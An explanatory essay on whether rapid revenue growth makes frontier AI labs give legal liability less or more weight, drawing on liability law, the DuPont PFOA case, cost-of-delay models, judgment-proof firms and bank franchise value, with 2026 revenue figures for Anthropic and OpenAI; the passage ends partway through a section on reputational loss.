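# Fast revenue growth and how AI labs weigh legal liability

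## What it means for a company to weigh liability, and how fast AI labs are growing

Frontier labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some have increased their revenue several-fold within a year. Meanwhile, plaintiffs have sued them over copied books, injured users and models released without enough safeguards.

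There are at least three views of how growth this fast affects a company's attitude to legal risk. One is that the company worries less about liability, because a month's delay now costs more in lost sales than a lawsuit probably would. Another is that it becomes more careful, because with large future profits it has more to lose from a ban or a scandal. A third is that growth matters little, and a lab's behaviour depends on its rivals, who controls it and how clear the law is. No study has measured how growth affects the labs' own legal decisions, so all three views are inferred from other industries and from how the labs have responded to lawsuits.

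### What a company can owe

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or for breaking a rule. A court can order a company to pay damages to whoever suffered the harm. The company can instead settle by paying the plaintiff an agreed sum to drop the case, usually without admitting fault. A regulator or court can also impose a fine, which goes to the state.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company owes money under an injunction only if it disobeys, so strictly speaking an injunction falls outside liability, but it can hurt the company more than a payment would. If a judge orders a lab to withdraw its main model, the lab can't sell that model from that day on.

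What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a lab releases a chatbot for teenagers without checking how it replies to a user who mentions suicide, and a user comes to harm. The family would have to show that a reasonable company would have run the check, and that doing so would have prevented the harm.

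Under strict liability, a company is responsible for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A law could make developers strictly liable for their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). If an agent then wiped a hospital's records, the developer would have to pay even if its testing had been the best in the industry.

US courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. They reserve these damages for conduct much worse than carelessness. Executives could plausibly face them if they read a test report showing that their model recommends lethal drug doses, buried the report and shipped the model anyway.

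### The basic decision rule

A company that saw liability purely as a cost would treat it like any other uncertain bill. Its expected liability is the chance that a court or regulator holds it liable, multiplied by the sum it would then owe, discounted for the time until payment. A precaution pays if it costs less than the expected liability it removes:

c < (fall in p) × L ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance that the company ends up liable, L is the amount it would owe, T is the number of years until it pays, and r is the yearly return it could earn on the money in the meantime.

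Suppose a lab is about to release a feature for medical questions, and two more weeks of testing would cost $4 million in wages and lost sales. The lab's lawyers think the testing would cut the chance of a successful lawsuit from 6% to 2%, and that losing would cost $200 million, payable in five years. The testing would therefore reduce the expected loss by 4% of $200 million, or $8 million. At a return of 10% a year, $8 million in five years is worth about $5 million today, so the lab should test. But if appeals would delay the payment to eight years, the benefit would be worth only about $3.7 million today, less than the cost of testing, even though the feature would be just as dangerous.

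The rule also gives a break-even probability, the chance of liability above which the testing would pay for itself. If the testing removed the risk completely, that probability would be about 3.2% on the five-year schedule.

The American judge Learned Hand used nearly the same inequality to define negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In his version, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm times the size of the harm. The two rules differ in L, which is the whole loss to everyone affected in Hand's rule but only what the company expects to pay in its own. Some victims never sue and others cannot prove what caused their injury, so a company can follow its own rule and still be negligent under Hand's.

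### Weight on liability

The rule describes a company that will give up exactly one dollar to remove one dollar of expected liability. Real companies may give up more or less. A company's weight on liability is how much it will give up, in money, delay or lost features, to reduce its expected liability by one dollar. With a weight of 1, the lab in the example would pay up to $5 million for its two weeks of testing. With a weight of 0.5, it would pay only up to $2.5 million, so it would ship the feature untested. With a weight of 2, it would pay up to $10 million, perhaps because its managers fear bad publicity or having to testify in court.

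An outsider sees only that the lab released its product without the precaution. The managers may have given little weight to liability, but other explanations fit equally well. They may have thought a lawsuit unlikely, rightly or wrongly. Or the precaution may have become more expensive, as it does when fast growth raises the sales lost in each week of delay. Nearly all the evidence on the subject is ambiguous in this way.

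Comparing what a company paid with what it earns shows what the company can afford, but gives little evidence of what it was willing to risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023. A $500 million legal bill would have been twelve times that. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in $500 million in under three days. If the bill came in 2026 for something the company did in 2023, the managers would have made their choice without knowing that the money would come. A reader who compared the bill only with 2026 revenue might wrongly conclude that they had never had much to fear.

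### What could reveal the weight

The most convincing evidence would be a costly delay together with a memo from the time that gives legal risk as the reason, but outsiders rarely get both.

Internal documents become public mainly through lawsuits and investigations. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a demand in October 2026 for information on consumer protection, privacy and product safety, and inquiries like this can bring such documents to light. But plaintiffs quote the worst memos, and legal privilege keeps most of the lawyers' advice confidential. A damning email may reflect one engineer's bad mood, and if no damning documents turn up, that may only mean the company trained its staff not to write such things down.

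Delayed or withdrawn products are better evidence in one respect, since the company gave something up, but its motive may not have been fear of liability. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than its cloud suppliers would sell it, so a release can be late because the company has too few chips. Conscience is another possible motive. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Managers with that duty might hold a model back for the sake of those people without thinking about a lawsuit.

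Insurance is an ambiguous sign of how seriously a company takes liability. A company that buys a lot of insurance is evidently concerned about liability, but once covered it has less reason to worry about each claim. A company without cover may be reckless, or may have found no insurer willing to sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can bear.

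A reserve is a sum that a company sets aside in its accounts for a legal loss it expects. US accounting rules require one only when the loss is probable and the company can estimate its size. A lab facing a 30% chance of a billion-dollar verdict might therefore properly show no reserve.

Contract terms show how hard a company's lawyers have worked to shift liability to others, which is different from preventing harm. They also reflect bargaining power. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with the outside organisations that test its models leave it with unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. Anthropic may have given the risk little thought, considered such claims unlikely, or wanted the testers badly enough to accept their terms. Even a firm cap on liability may protect a company less than it appears to, since Anthropic says it is unclear whether such limits will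 hold up when AI agents act on a customer's behalf.

A company that lobbies for a cap on damages expects damages to matter. But lobbying costs little compared with a large lab's revenue, and a company may also support a strict law because the law would be harder for its rivals to meet.

Anthropic's S-1 is a prospectus, written for buyers of shares and checked line by line by lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what managers would give up when a release date is at stake. Its risk warnings fill about 94 of more than 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That length may overstate how worried the company is, because investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, and a long list of warnings helps protect against such suits. The filing may also understate how much the company would give up for safety. Mowshowitz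 (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company to investors.

### How fast the labs are growing

News reports on the labs' growth often mix two kinds of figures. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. One strong month can therefore raise run-rate revenue quickly.

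Anthropic's best-known revenue figures for the first half of 2026 are run rates. Willison (2026) collected them from the company's announcements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025, and The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) puts it at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

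The revenue booked in the S-1 and its first amendment is fairly close to the announced run rates. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, or about $46 billion a year, close to the run rate announced in May. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the amended filing gives unaudited third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion. The $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz cited from Bloomberg was slightly low.

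OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet had to publish audited accounts, so its revenue figures are all run rates reported in the press. In August 2026 the rate was above $40 billion, roughly double that of late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). In September investors heard that it was $70 billion, but OpenAI then told them the true figure was $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

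| Period | Anthropic, booked revenue | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2023 | $41m | – | – |
| Year 2024 | $386m | – | – |
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.382bn | $4bn (July) | – |
| Year 2025 | $4.585bn | about $9bn (year-end) | about $20bn (year-end, inferred from the August 2026 report) |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.731bn | – | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.555bn | above $30bn (early April); above $47bn (May) | – |
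| Third quarter 2026 | $16.956bn | above $65bn (end of July); about $71bn (end of September, Ehsan's calculation) | above $40bn (August); about $50bn (September, corrected from $70bn) |
| October 2026 | – | about $81bn (end of month) | – |
| November 2026 | – | – | about $50bn (end of month) |

Fortune (2026) cautioned that the labs may not calculate run rate in the same way, so it is safer to compare figures within each run-rate column than between the two. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in the ten months to October 2026, and its booked revenue in the third quarter was twelve times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's run rate rose about two and a half times between the end of 2025 and September, then did not rise for two months. If growth affects how a lab weighs liability, the effect should by now be stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

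Even Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company told investors not to expect comparable growth in future. It also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented extra computing power at short notice.

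Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reported. That is around $2 billion of the $33.2 billion it booked in the first nine months of the year. Breaking a usage policy is not necessarily breaking the law, and the S-1 gives no dollar figure for the legal risk these customers brought. But screening them out sooner would have been a precaution in the decision rule's sense, and its cost would have included up to $2 billion in lost sales.

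## The case that fast growth makes legal risk count for less

Fast growth may make legal risk count for less because a precaution that takes time or drives customers away becomes more expensive as sales rise, while the lawsuit it might prevent may be no more likely and no larger than before. For example, turning away customers who broke its usage policies would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023, because it had far more sales to lose.

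This argument combines ideas from three groups who were writing about other subjects: two scholars who found that a polluter could profit by ignoring a legal risk, product development specialists who estimated the financial cost of delay, and startup investors who tell founders to prioritize growth over almost everything else.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

For about six decades, the American chemical company DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, with PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water near the company's West Virginia plant and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the emissions, or carry on as before. The legal and medical departments favoured stopping, but DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

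*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from later lawsuits to calculate what each option was worth to DuPont's shareholders. According to a memo on the meeting, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which comes to $18.8 million in present value.

By comparison, DuPont eventually paid roughly $1.14 billion in fines and settlements. West Virginia fined it $200,000 in 1997. In 2005 it settled with local residents for a reported $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it settled some 3,500 personal lawsuits for about $670 million. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the return on US Treasury bills at the time, the total comes to about $100 million.

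So the incinerator would have cost $19 million and saved $100 million, if DuPont was sure to be caught. At a lower chance p it would have saved only p × $100 million on average, which gives the break-even probability:

p = 18.8 ÷ 100 ≈ 19%

If the chance of being caught was below 19%, a company that cared only about money would not have built the incinerator. Giving up PFOA altogether would have left DuPont worse off financially even if it had been certain of being caught, because the profits at stake were worth between $760 million and $1.5 billion in 1984 dollars, several times the sanctions.

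The 19% break-even probability leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the figure. The figure also depends on an incinerator built in 1984 removing the whole liability, although DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951. If the incinerator had removed only half of the liability, the break-even probability would have been 38%.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales infer that it was below 19% from how much luck the plaintiffs later needed. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. Candid emails by one of DuPont's own lawyers turned up on the company's servers. West Virginia's supreme court had just begun to let people exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill. The plaintiffs'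 lawyers spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 residents, which let a panel of scientists link PFOA to six diseases. If four such events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

That multiplication probably makes DuPont look safer than it was. It gives the chance of reaching a big settlement by one route, but another lawyer, leaked memo or state's courts might also have led to one. In a 2017 summary of their work, Shapira and Zingales also pointed to 3M, DuPont's supplier of PFOA, which had avoided such heavy liability up to then. But 3M has since settled claims over the same family of chemicals, including New Jersey's in 2025.

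It is also possible that nobody at the meeting weighed the incinerator's cost against the expected liability. The memo left out key details of what DuPont's scientists knew, and it recorded a consensus that PFOA was harmless at low levels. Executives who believed that would have decided against the incinerator however much weight they gave to liability.

### Why the delay mattered so much

If DuPont had owed the same $1.14 billion in 1984, the break-even probability would have been under 2%, and the incinerator would have been an easy choice. The long wait before payment raised that probability to 19%. The 2017 settlement was the largest payment, at $670 million, but discounted at 9.8% a year it was worth only about $31 million in 1984. The smaller sums agreed in 2005 made up two thirds of the $100 million that all the payments were worth in 1984. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every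 payment had come ten years sooner, the sanctions would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the break-even probability would have been 7.4%.

DuPont caused some of the delay itself. It numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects and required recipients to return them for shredding. When company scientists asked for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Once the lawsuits began, the company slowed them with motions and appeals.

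This part of the argument applies only partly to AI labs. People who drink contaminated water may not fall ill for decades and may never learn why, whereas someone who loses money because an AI agent emptied the wrong account will know within a week. At DuPont's discount rate, a payment due in 33 years is worth about 5% of its full amount today, but one due in five years is worth 63%. A lab that expects claims within a few years can't rely on delay to reduce their present value much, unless the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace.

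### How often ignoring the risk pays

Shapira and Zingales say that one case cannot show how common such decisions are. They picked DuPont because it was a respected company with a reputation to protect, which should have made it one of the least likely to take the risk. But DuPont's files became public because things had gone badly wrong. To study companies that took the same gamble and were never caught, or that built the incinerator and never made the news, researchers would need internal files that no outsider has seen.

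*Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) examined 845 civil cases that the EPA brought under the Clean Air Act against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. For each case, it estimated how much the company gained by delaying the cost of compliance, then subtracted the penalty. The gain exceeded the penalty in 36% of all cases and in almost all cases involving the largest violations. For example, the copper producer ASARCO delayed spending about $150 million on pollution controls at an Arizona smelter. The delay was worth $32.6 million by a cautious estimate, while the penalty and accompanying community projects cost $13.5 million.

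These companies profited even though the EPA caught them, so even the certainty of being caught would not have deterred a company that cared only about money. But the cases cover only violations that the agency found and took to court, and a company that made money from a violation did not necessarily plan to. The EPA also set these penalties well below what the law allowed. A jury in an injury case might be less lenient.

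### What growth adds

Nothing in the DuPont calculation depends on growth. Growth comes in through the cost of the precaution, when the precaution takes time.

Product developers have long tried to measure what delays cost. O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* credits the concept to Donald Reinertsen, a writer on product development, who defined cost of delay as the income a company loses if a project is a month late. O'Reilly's *Time-To-Market Is Not Free* puts that cost at more than $1 million a day in pretax profit for major projects at large companies. *New Product Development* cites an older McKinsey finding that companies lost 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped a product six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent its development budget by half. Those figures imply that a manager should nearly always spend more to avoid a delay.

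A simple model shows how growth changes the sum. Suppose a new product would earn revenue at a yearly rate of R0 when it launches, growing at a continuous rate g, and the managers look H years ahead. A delay of δ years moves the whole curve to the right. By the end of the H years, the company has covered only the first H − δ years of the curve, so it has missed the last stretch. The revenue it loses is the area under that stretch:

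lost revenue = (R0 ÷ g) × e^(gH) × (1 − e^(−gδ))

A month's delay therefore costs the company its last month before the horizon, which for a growing product is the most lucrative.

If a product starts at $1 billion a year in revenue, a one-month delay costs $150 million over a three-year horizon at g = 0.2, or growth of about 22% a year. At g = 1, when revenue multiplies by about 2.7 each year, the same delay costs $1.6 billion. If the company would owe a fixed $5 billion for losing a lawsuit over the product, a month of extra testing has to cut the chance of losing by at least 3 percentage points to pay for itself at the slower rate, and by at least 32 points at the faster rate. If the lawyers put the chance at 20% to begin with, the month of testing would not be worth its cost at the faster rate even if it removed the risk completely.

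The company gives liability a weight of 1 in both cases, and only the cost of waiting has changed. This suggests a way to distinguish the effect from indifference to liability. A fast-growing lab that thinks like this would refuse precautions that delay a release but buy any that cost only money, such as licences for training data or more testers working in parallel, whereas a lab that had stopped caring about liability would skip both kinds.

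### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The model treats all revenue as profit. If the company kept only 20 cents of each extra dollar, the thresholds would fall to 0.6 and 6.4 points. The model also does not discount future amounts. Discounting would reduce both the lost sales and the liability, but it would probably reduce the liability more and raise the thresholds, because companies usually pay legal damages later than they collect revenue from sales.

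The growth assumption matters more. At g = 1, revenue multiplies by 20 in three years. Anthropic's booked revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so g = 1 is not extreme for a single year. But three more years at that rate would take Anthropic from about $68 billion a year, its pace in that quarter, to more than $1.3 trillion a year. If growth at g = 1 stops after one year and revenue then stays level, the last month before the horizon is worth only $227 million and the threshold falls from 32 points to 4.5.

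The effect of growth also depends on whether the company can catch up after a delay. In the model, a product released a month late stays a month behind permanently, which may be true when a product grows by word of mouth. If sales depend instead on the AI's quality or on how many chips the lab can rent, a late product may soon sell as well as it would have if released on time. The company then loses only its first month of revenue, about $85 million at either growth rate, and growth makes almost no difference to the threshold.

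The table gives the fall in the chance of liability, in percentage points, that would justify a month's delay under each assumption.

| Assumption | Slower growth (g = 0.2) | Faster growth (g = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed $5bn liability, as in the basic model | 3 | 32 |
| The same, with a 20% profit margin | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| The same as the basic model, but growth stops after one year | 2 | 4.5 |
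| The same as the basic model, but the company catches up after the delay | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Liability equal to half of three years' revenue | 7 | 17 |

### When liability grows with use

The last row drops the fixed $5 billion. A fixed sum works well for some claims, such as the copyright claims over training data that Anthropic settled with a group of authors, because they depend mainly on how many works a lab copied, and that number does not rise when the lab gains customers. Injuries to users, however, rise with the number of users. If twice as many people asked a chatbot for medical advice, bad answers would probably harm about twice as many people.

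Suppose the company would owe half of the revenue the product brings in over the three years. That is about $2.1 billion at g = 0.2 and about $9.5 billion at g = 1. The month's delay costs the same as before, so the threshold rises from about 7 points to 17. Faster growth now makes delay a little over twice as hard to justify, compared with nearly eleven times as hard under a fixed liability. The threshold still rises because the final month brings in a larger share of total revenue when growth is fast, 8.4% at g = 1 compared with 3.7% at g = 0.2.

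A liability of half of revenue is an arbitrary assumption, and a rather high one. At 5% of revenue, both thresholds would be ten times as high, and the fast-growing company would need to cut its chance of losing by 168 percentage points, which is impossible. So for products that earn a lot and seldom hurt anyone, growth can rule out delay even when liability grows as fast as use.

Some liabilities that look fixed also grow with the defendant. Punitive damages can, because judges and jurors tend to consider how rich the company is. Shapira and Zingales report that plaintiffs in the PFOA trials called a single expert when arguing over the size of DuPont's punishment. The expert testified about how much money the company made per minute.

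When liability grows with use, there is also an argument for launching at once and finishing the testing while customers use the product. Faster growth means that a smaller share of users ever use the untested version. In the model, only about 0.5% of three years' revenue comes in the first month at g = 1, compared with 2% at g = 0.2. If the testers find a flaw after a month and the company fixes it, nearly all the use, and so nearly all the potential injuries, is still to come.

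The case for launching first and fixing flaws later holds only if the company can fix the flaw and the early harm is small. A lab can patch a chatbot that gives bad dosing advice, but it can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Launching with a known danger also gives plaintiffs an argument for punitive damages. And if the fix would reduce sales, managers face the same trade-off a month later with more revenue at stake.

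### Why a shrinking debt is still a debt

A simpler version of the argument is that a fast-growing company stops worrying about lawsuits because their cost becomes small next to its revenue, as a $500 million bill did for Anthropic between 2023 and 2026.

Fast revenue growth gives a solvent, risk-neutral company no reason to care less about legal risk. Such a company treats a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same as a certain loss of $5 million. A precaution that removes that chance for $4 million leaves it $1 million better off on average, whether its revenue is $50 million or $50 billion. Shapira and Zingales assume that DuPont is risk-neutral, reasoning that shareholders who own many companies care about average results.

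A liability's share of revenue can matter if managers fear ruin. If a company worth $600 million faces the same 1% chance of a $500 million loss, its managers might pay $10 million to remove the risk, twice the expected cost, because losing would cost them the company. Once the company is worth $60 billion, they have no reason to pay more than $5 million. Growth has lowered their weight on liability from 2 to 1 by removing the extra caution, but it gives them no reason to go below 1 and ignore losses they can easily afford to prevent. A company too poor to pay its debts in full can ignore whatever it could never pay, so growth may make it more careful.

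### Scarce money and scarce attention

Young companies often pay a lot for capital, so they discount the cost of distant lawsuits heavily. In the earlier example of a lab testing a medical feature, spending $4 million on testing was worthwhile if the lab could earn 10% a year by investing the money elsewhere in the business. If it could earn 25%, the liability removed by testing would be worth only $2.6 million today, and the lab would ship without testing.

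There is good evidence that companies short of money take fewer precautions. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied toxic releases by listed US companies. To test whether financing affected pollution, they looked at events that made money easier to raise for unrelated reasons, such as a 2004 tax break on foreign profits brought home, or a rise in the value of property a company could borrow against. In a later account, Xu and Kim report that easier finance reduced toxic releases by 8% to 18%. The effect was much stronger for small polluters than for large ones, which the EPA watches more closely. Goetz (2018) found a similar effect when a change in US monetary policy made borrowing easier for some companies. Those companies concentrated their clean-up spending on the plants where regulation could cost them most.

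This evidence supports the argument only for labs at an early stage. A lab with few customers and impatient investors is like a factory that is short of cash, but rapid revenue growth should eventually end the shortage and make precautions easier to afford. The exception is a lab whose costs grow faster than its revenue, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026.

Founders may run short of attention even when they have enough money. Graham (2012), co-founder of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, tells founders in *Startup = Growth* that they can use growth as a compass for almost every decision. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman calls an extreme form of this advice blitzscaling. In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, he defines it as putting speed ahead of efficiency when the future is uncertain, because what matters is being the first company to reach a large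 scale. Hoffman and Yeh (2019), in *The Blitzscaling Basics*, present it as the way a startup becomes a company with millions or billions of users.

When Fortune (2018) asked Hoffman about the advice to ignore customers, the reason discussed was that founders can let some problems wait while they deal with more dangerous ones. Hoffman was talking about complaints and customer service, not lawsuits, but the reasoning could easily extend to lawsuits. A founder whose servers are failing this week might put off a claim that will reach court in three years. But all of this is advice from investors, and it doesn't measure what managers do when they receive a legal warning. For example, a founder who lets customers' emails pile up may still answer a regulator's letter the same day.

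Hoffman also tells founders that they will probably replace about half of their management team as the company grows. That turnover could also weaken liability, because a manager who approves a risky launch and expects to be elsewhere in two years may never have to answer for it. Much the same happened at DuPont, though over decades. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time the press began to report on PFOA in the early 2000s, the main decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention.

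### Hoping that scale will change the law

A company may also give a legal risk less weight because it expects the law to move in its favour once enough people depend on the product. The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for building a business that depends on changing the law, and ride-hailing is the usual example. Such a company expects p in the decision rule to fall as the company grows. Each month of delay then means fewer sales and fewer users to defend the company when lawmakers meet.

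A company can benefit from releasing a product before it is regulated, as DuPont did with PFOA. Shapira and Zingales describe how large chemical companies, including DuPont, lobbied over the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The act presumed that chemicals already on the market were safe, so the EPA could not demand tests of PFOA unless it already had evidence of a substantial risk. An AI lab that expected a future law to treat existing models the same way would have a reason to release early besides this year's sales.

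A lab that counts on growth to make legal risk matter less may be wrong, because size attracts regulators as well as allies. The EPA concentrates its inspections on large polluters, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic after a year of very fast growth.

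## The case that fast growth gives a company more to lose

A court can't collect more than a company owns, so a company with little money has little to lose from an enormous lawsuit. As the company grows, it can pay more of any judgment, and it also has more future profits to lose if it is banned or its customers leave. Growth should therefore make it more careful. Economists developed this argument to explain accidents and bank failures, and it depends more on how much a company has than on how fast it grew.

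### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. The legal economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a possible debt of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. A company with assets A that faces a liability L therefore counts only the smaller of the two:

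expected loss to the company = p × min(L, A)

Suppose a lab faces a 5% chance of owing $20 billion and could remove the risk for $200 million. If the lab is worth $1 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is $50 million and it skips the precaution. If it is worth $20 billion or more, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it pays for the precaution. The precaution becomes worthwhile above $4 billion, where 5% of the lab's value exceeds $200 million. Growth beyond $20 billion doesn't increase the expected loss, because the lab could already pay the full liability.

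Both labs would owe $1 billion on average. The poorer lab will give up at most $50 million to avoid that, so its weight on liability is 0.05. The richer lab has a weight of 1, meaning it will give up as much as the full $1 billion.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the $200 million precaution only cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%. Under strict liability, the lab pays for any accident that still happens, so the precaution saves it 2% of its assets and is worth buying only once its assets reach $10 billion. Under negligence, a lab that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the precaution is all that reasonable care requires, it saves the lab 5% of its assets and is worth buying once its assets reach $4 billion. This assumes the lab knows what a court will count as reasonable.

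Growth also gives a company a reason to insure. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 debt, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he could never have paid himself. Below a certain level of wealth, even someone who dislikes risk does better without insurance. A company that grows past that level and buys cover may become more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer can check its precautions. If the insurer can, it will charge less for good precautions, but otherwise the company has less reason to take them.

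A richer company may take less care than a poorer one. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care, because money it spends on precautions might otherwise have gone to its victims. Consider a company worth $1 billion with a 60% chance of owing $1.5 billion. It could cut that chance to 40% by spending $320 million, but this would reduce the expected harm by only $300 million, so society would be better off without the precaution. Without it, the owners have a 40% chance of keeping $1 billion, worth $400 million on average. With it, they have a 60% chance of keeping $680 million, worth $408 million, so they buy it. A company worth $5 billion would not, because it would have to pay the $1.5 billion in full and the precaution would save it only $300 million on average.

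This subsidy matters only when the company is quite likely to go bankrupt. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the subsidy matters less as harm becomes less likely. For the lab with a 5% risk, it would be worth at most five cents for each dollar spent on precautions.

Shavell notes that the money a company makes from a risky activity also counts as part of its assets if victims can collect it, so a dangerous product that sells well raises its maker's stake in making it safe. A company can also raise money by selling shares in its future profits, though investors may not want them right after a disaster. Some companies shield their assets, for instance by putting a risky business in a separate subsidiary with little money of its own, and growth at the parent company then does little to make the subsidiary careful.

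### What banks had to lose

If a regulator bans a lab's main product, the lab loses part of its franchise value, the value of its future profits.

Most of the research on franchise value is about banks. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates the idea with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and no special source of profit. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because they will earn a lot if the loan is repaid and lose very little if the bank fails. The start-up becomes an industry leader and a lucrative client. Now that the owners have a profitable business to protect, they stop making risky loans and build up the bank's capital.

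Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same idea to explain the American bank failures of the 1980s, which averaged almost 100 a year. For decades, legal limits on where banks could open branches had protected them from competition and made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, valuable. Then competition increased and charters lost value. Keeley argued that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital. A working paper of the same title, Keeley (1988), tested this using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

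Demsetz and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. Those with higher franchise value held more capital, and their share prices swung less. They were about as willing as other banks to make risky loans, but spread them over a wider range of borrowers. *Franchise Value Matters* (2023) linked tougher competition among banks in Japan to more lending at interest rates that were low for the borrower's financial health.

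*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) found the opposite in newer data. Among US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. One possible reason is that profitable banks can borrow more and so take risks on a larger scale, as *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) argues. According to that paper, this fits some of the differences between banks before the 2008 crisis. In De Nicolò's models, a bank with more to lose still has a reason to be careful, but other forces can outweigh it. So the bank research gives stronger support for this motive than for the prediction that valuable companies will be safer overall.

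Like a bank charter, a lab's position gets much of its value from profits it has yet to earn. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar interview from before Anthropic's listing, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes valued the company at $965 billion, based on its latest funding round. Suppose an accident could lead to a ban that halved this value. A precaution that lowered the chance of the ban by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $480 million to shareholders, even if no victim ever collected damages.

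The comparison with banks is weaker on competition. The law kept rivals out of a bank's territory, so the bank could keep its profits by avoiding foolish loans, but a lab has to stay ahead of its rivals. Rolfes says that Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that they can hardly switch, and that cheap open models from the chipmaker Nvidia could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. A valuable position can therefore also give a lab a reason to hurry, because it may lose its profits if it spends an extra month on testing and a rival doesn't.

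A bank that becomes insolvent can lose its whole business, whereas a rich lab that loses a lawsuit usually pays and continues operating. Franchise value therefore gives a lab little extra reason to avoid an ordinary damages claim. It matters most when a lab risks a ban, an order to withdraw a model, or a scandal that drives customers away.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Whether a scandal drives customers away seems to depend on who was hurt. To measure the damage, researchers take the drop in a company's market value when the news breaks and subtract the fine and other legal costs. They treat what remains as the loss of reputation, meaning the business that investors expect the company to lose.

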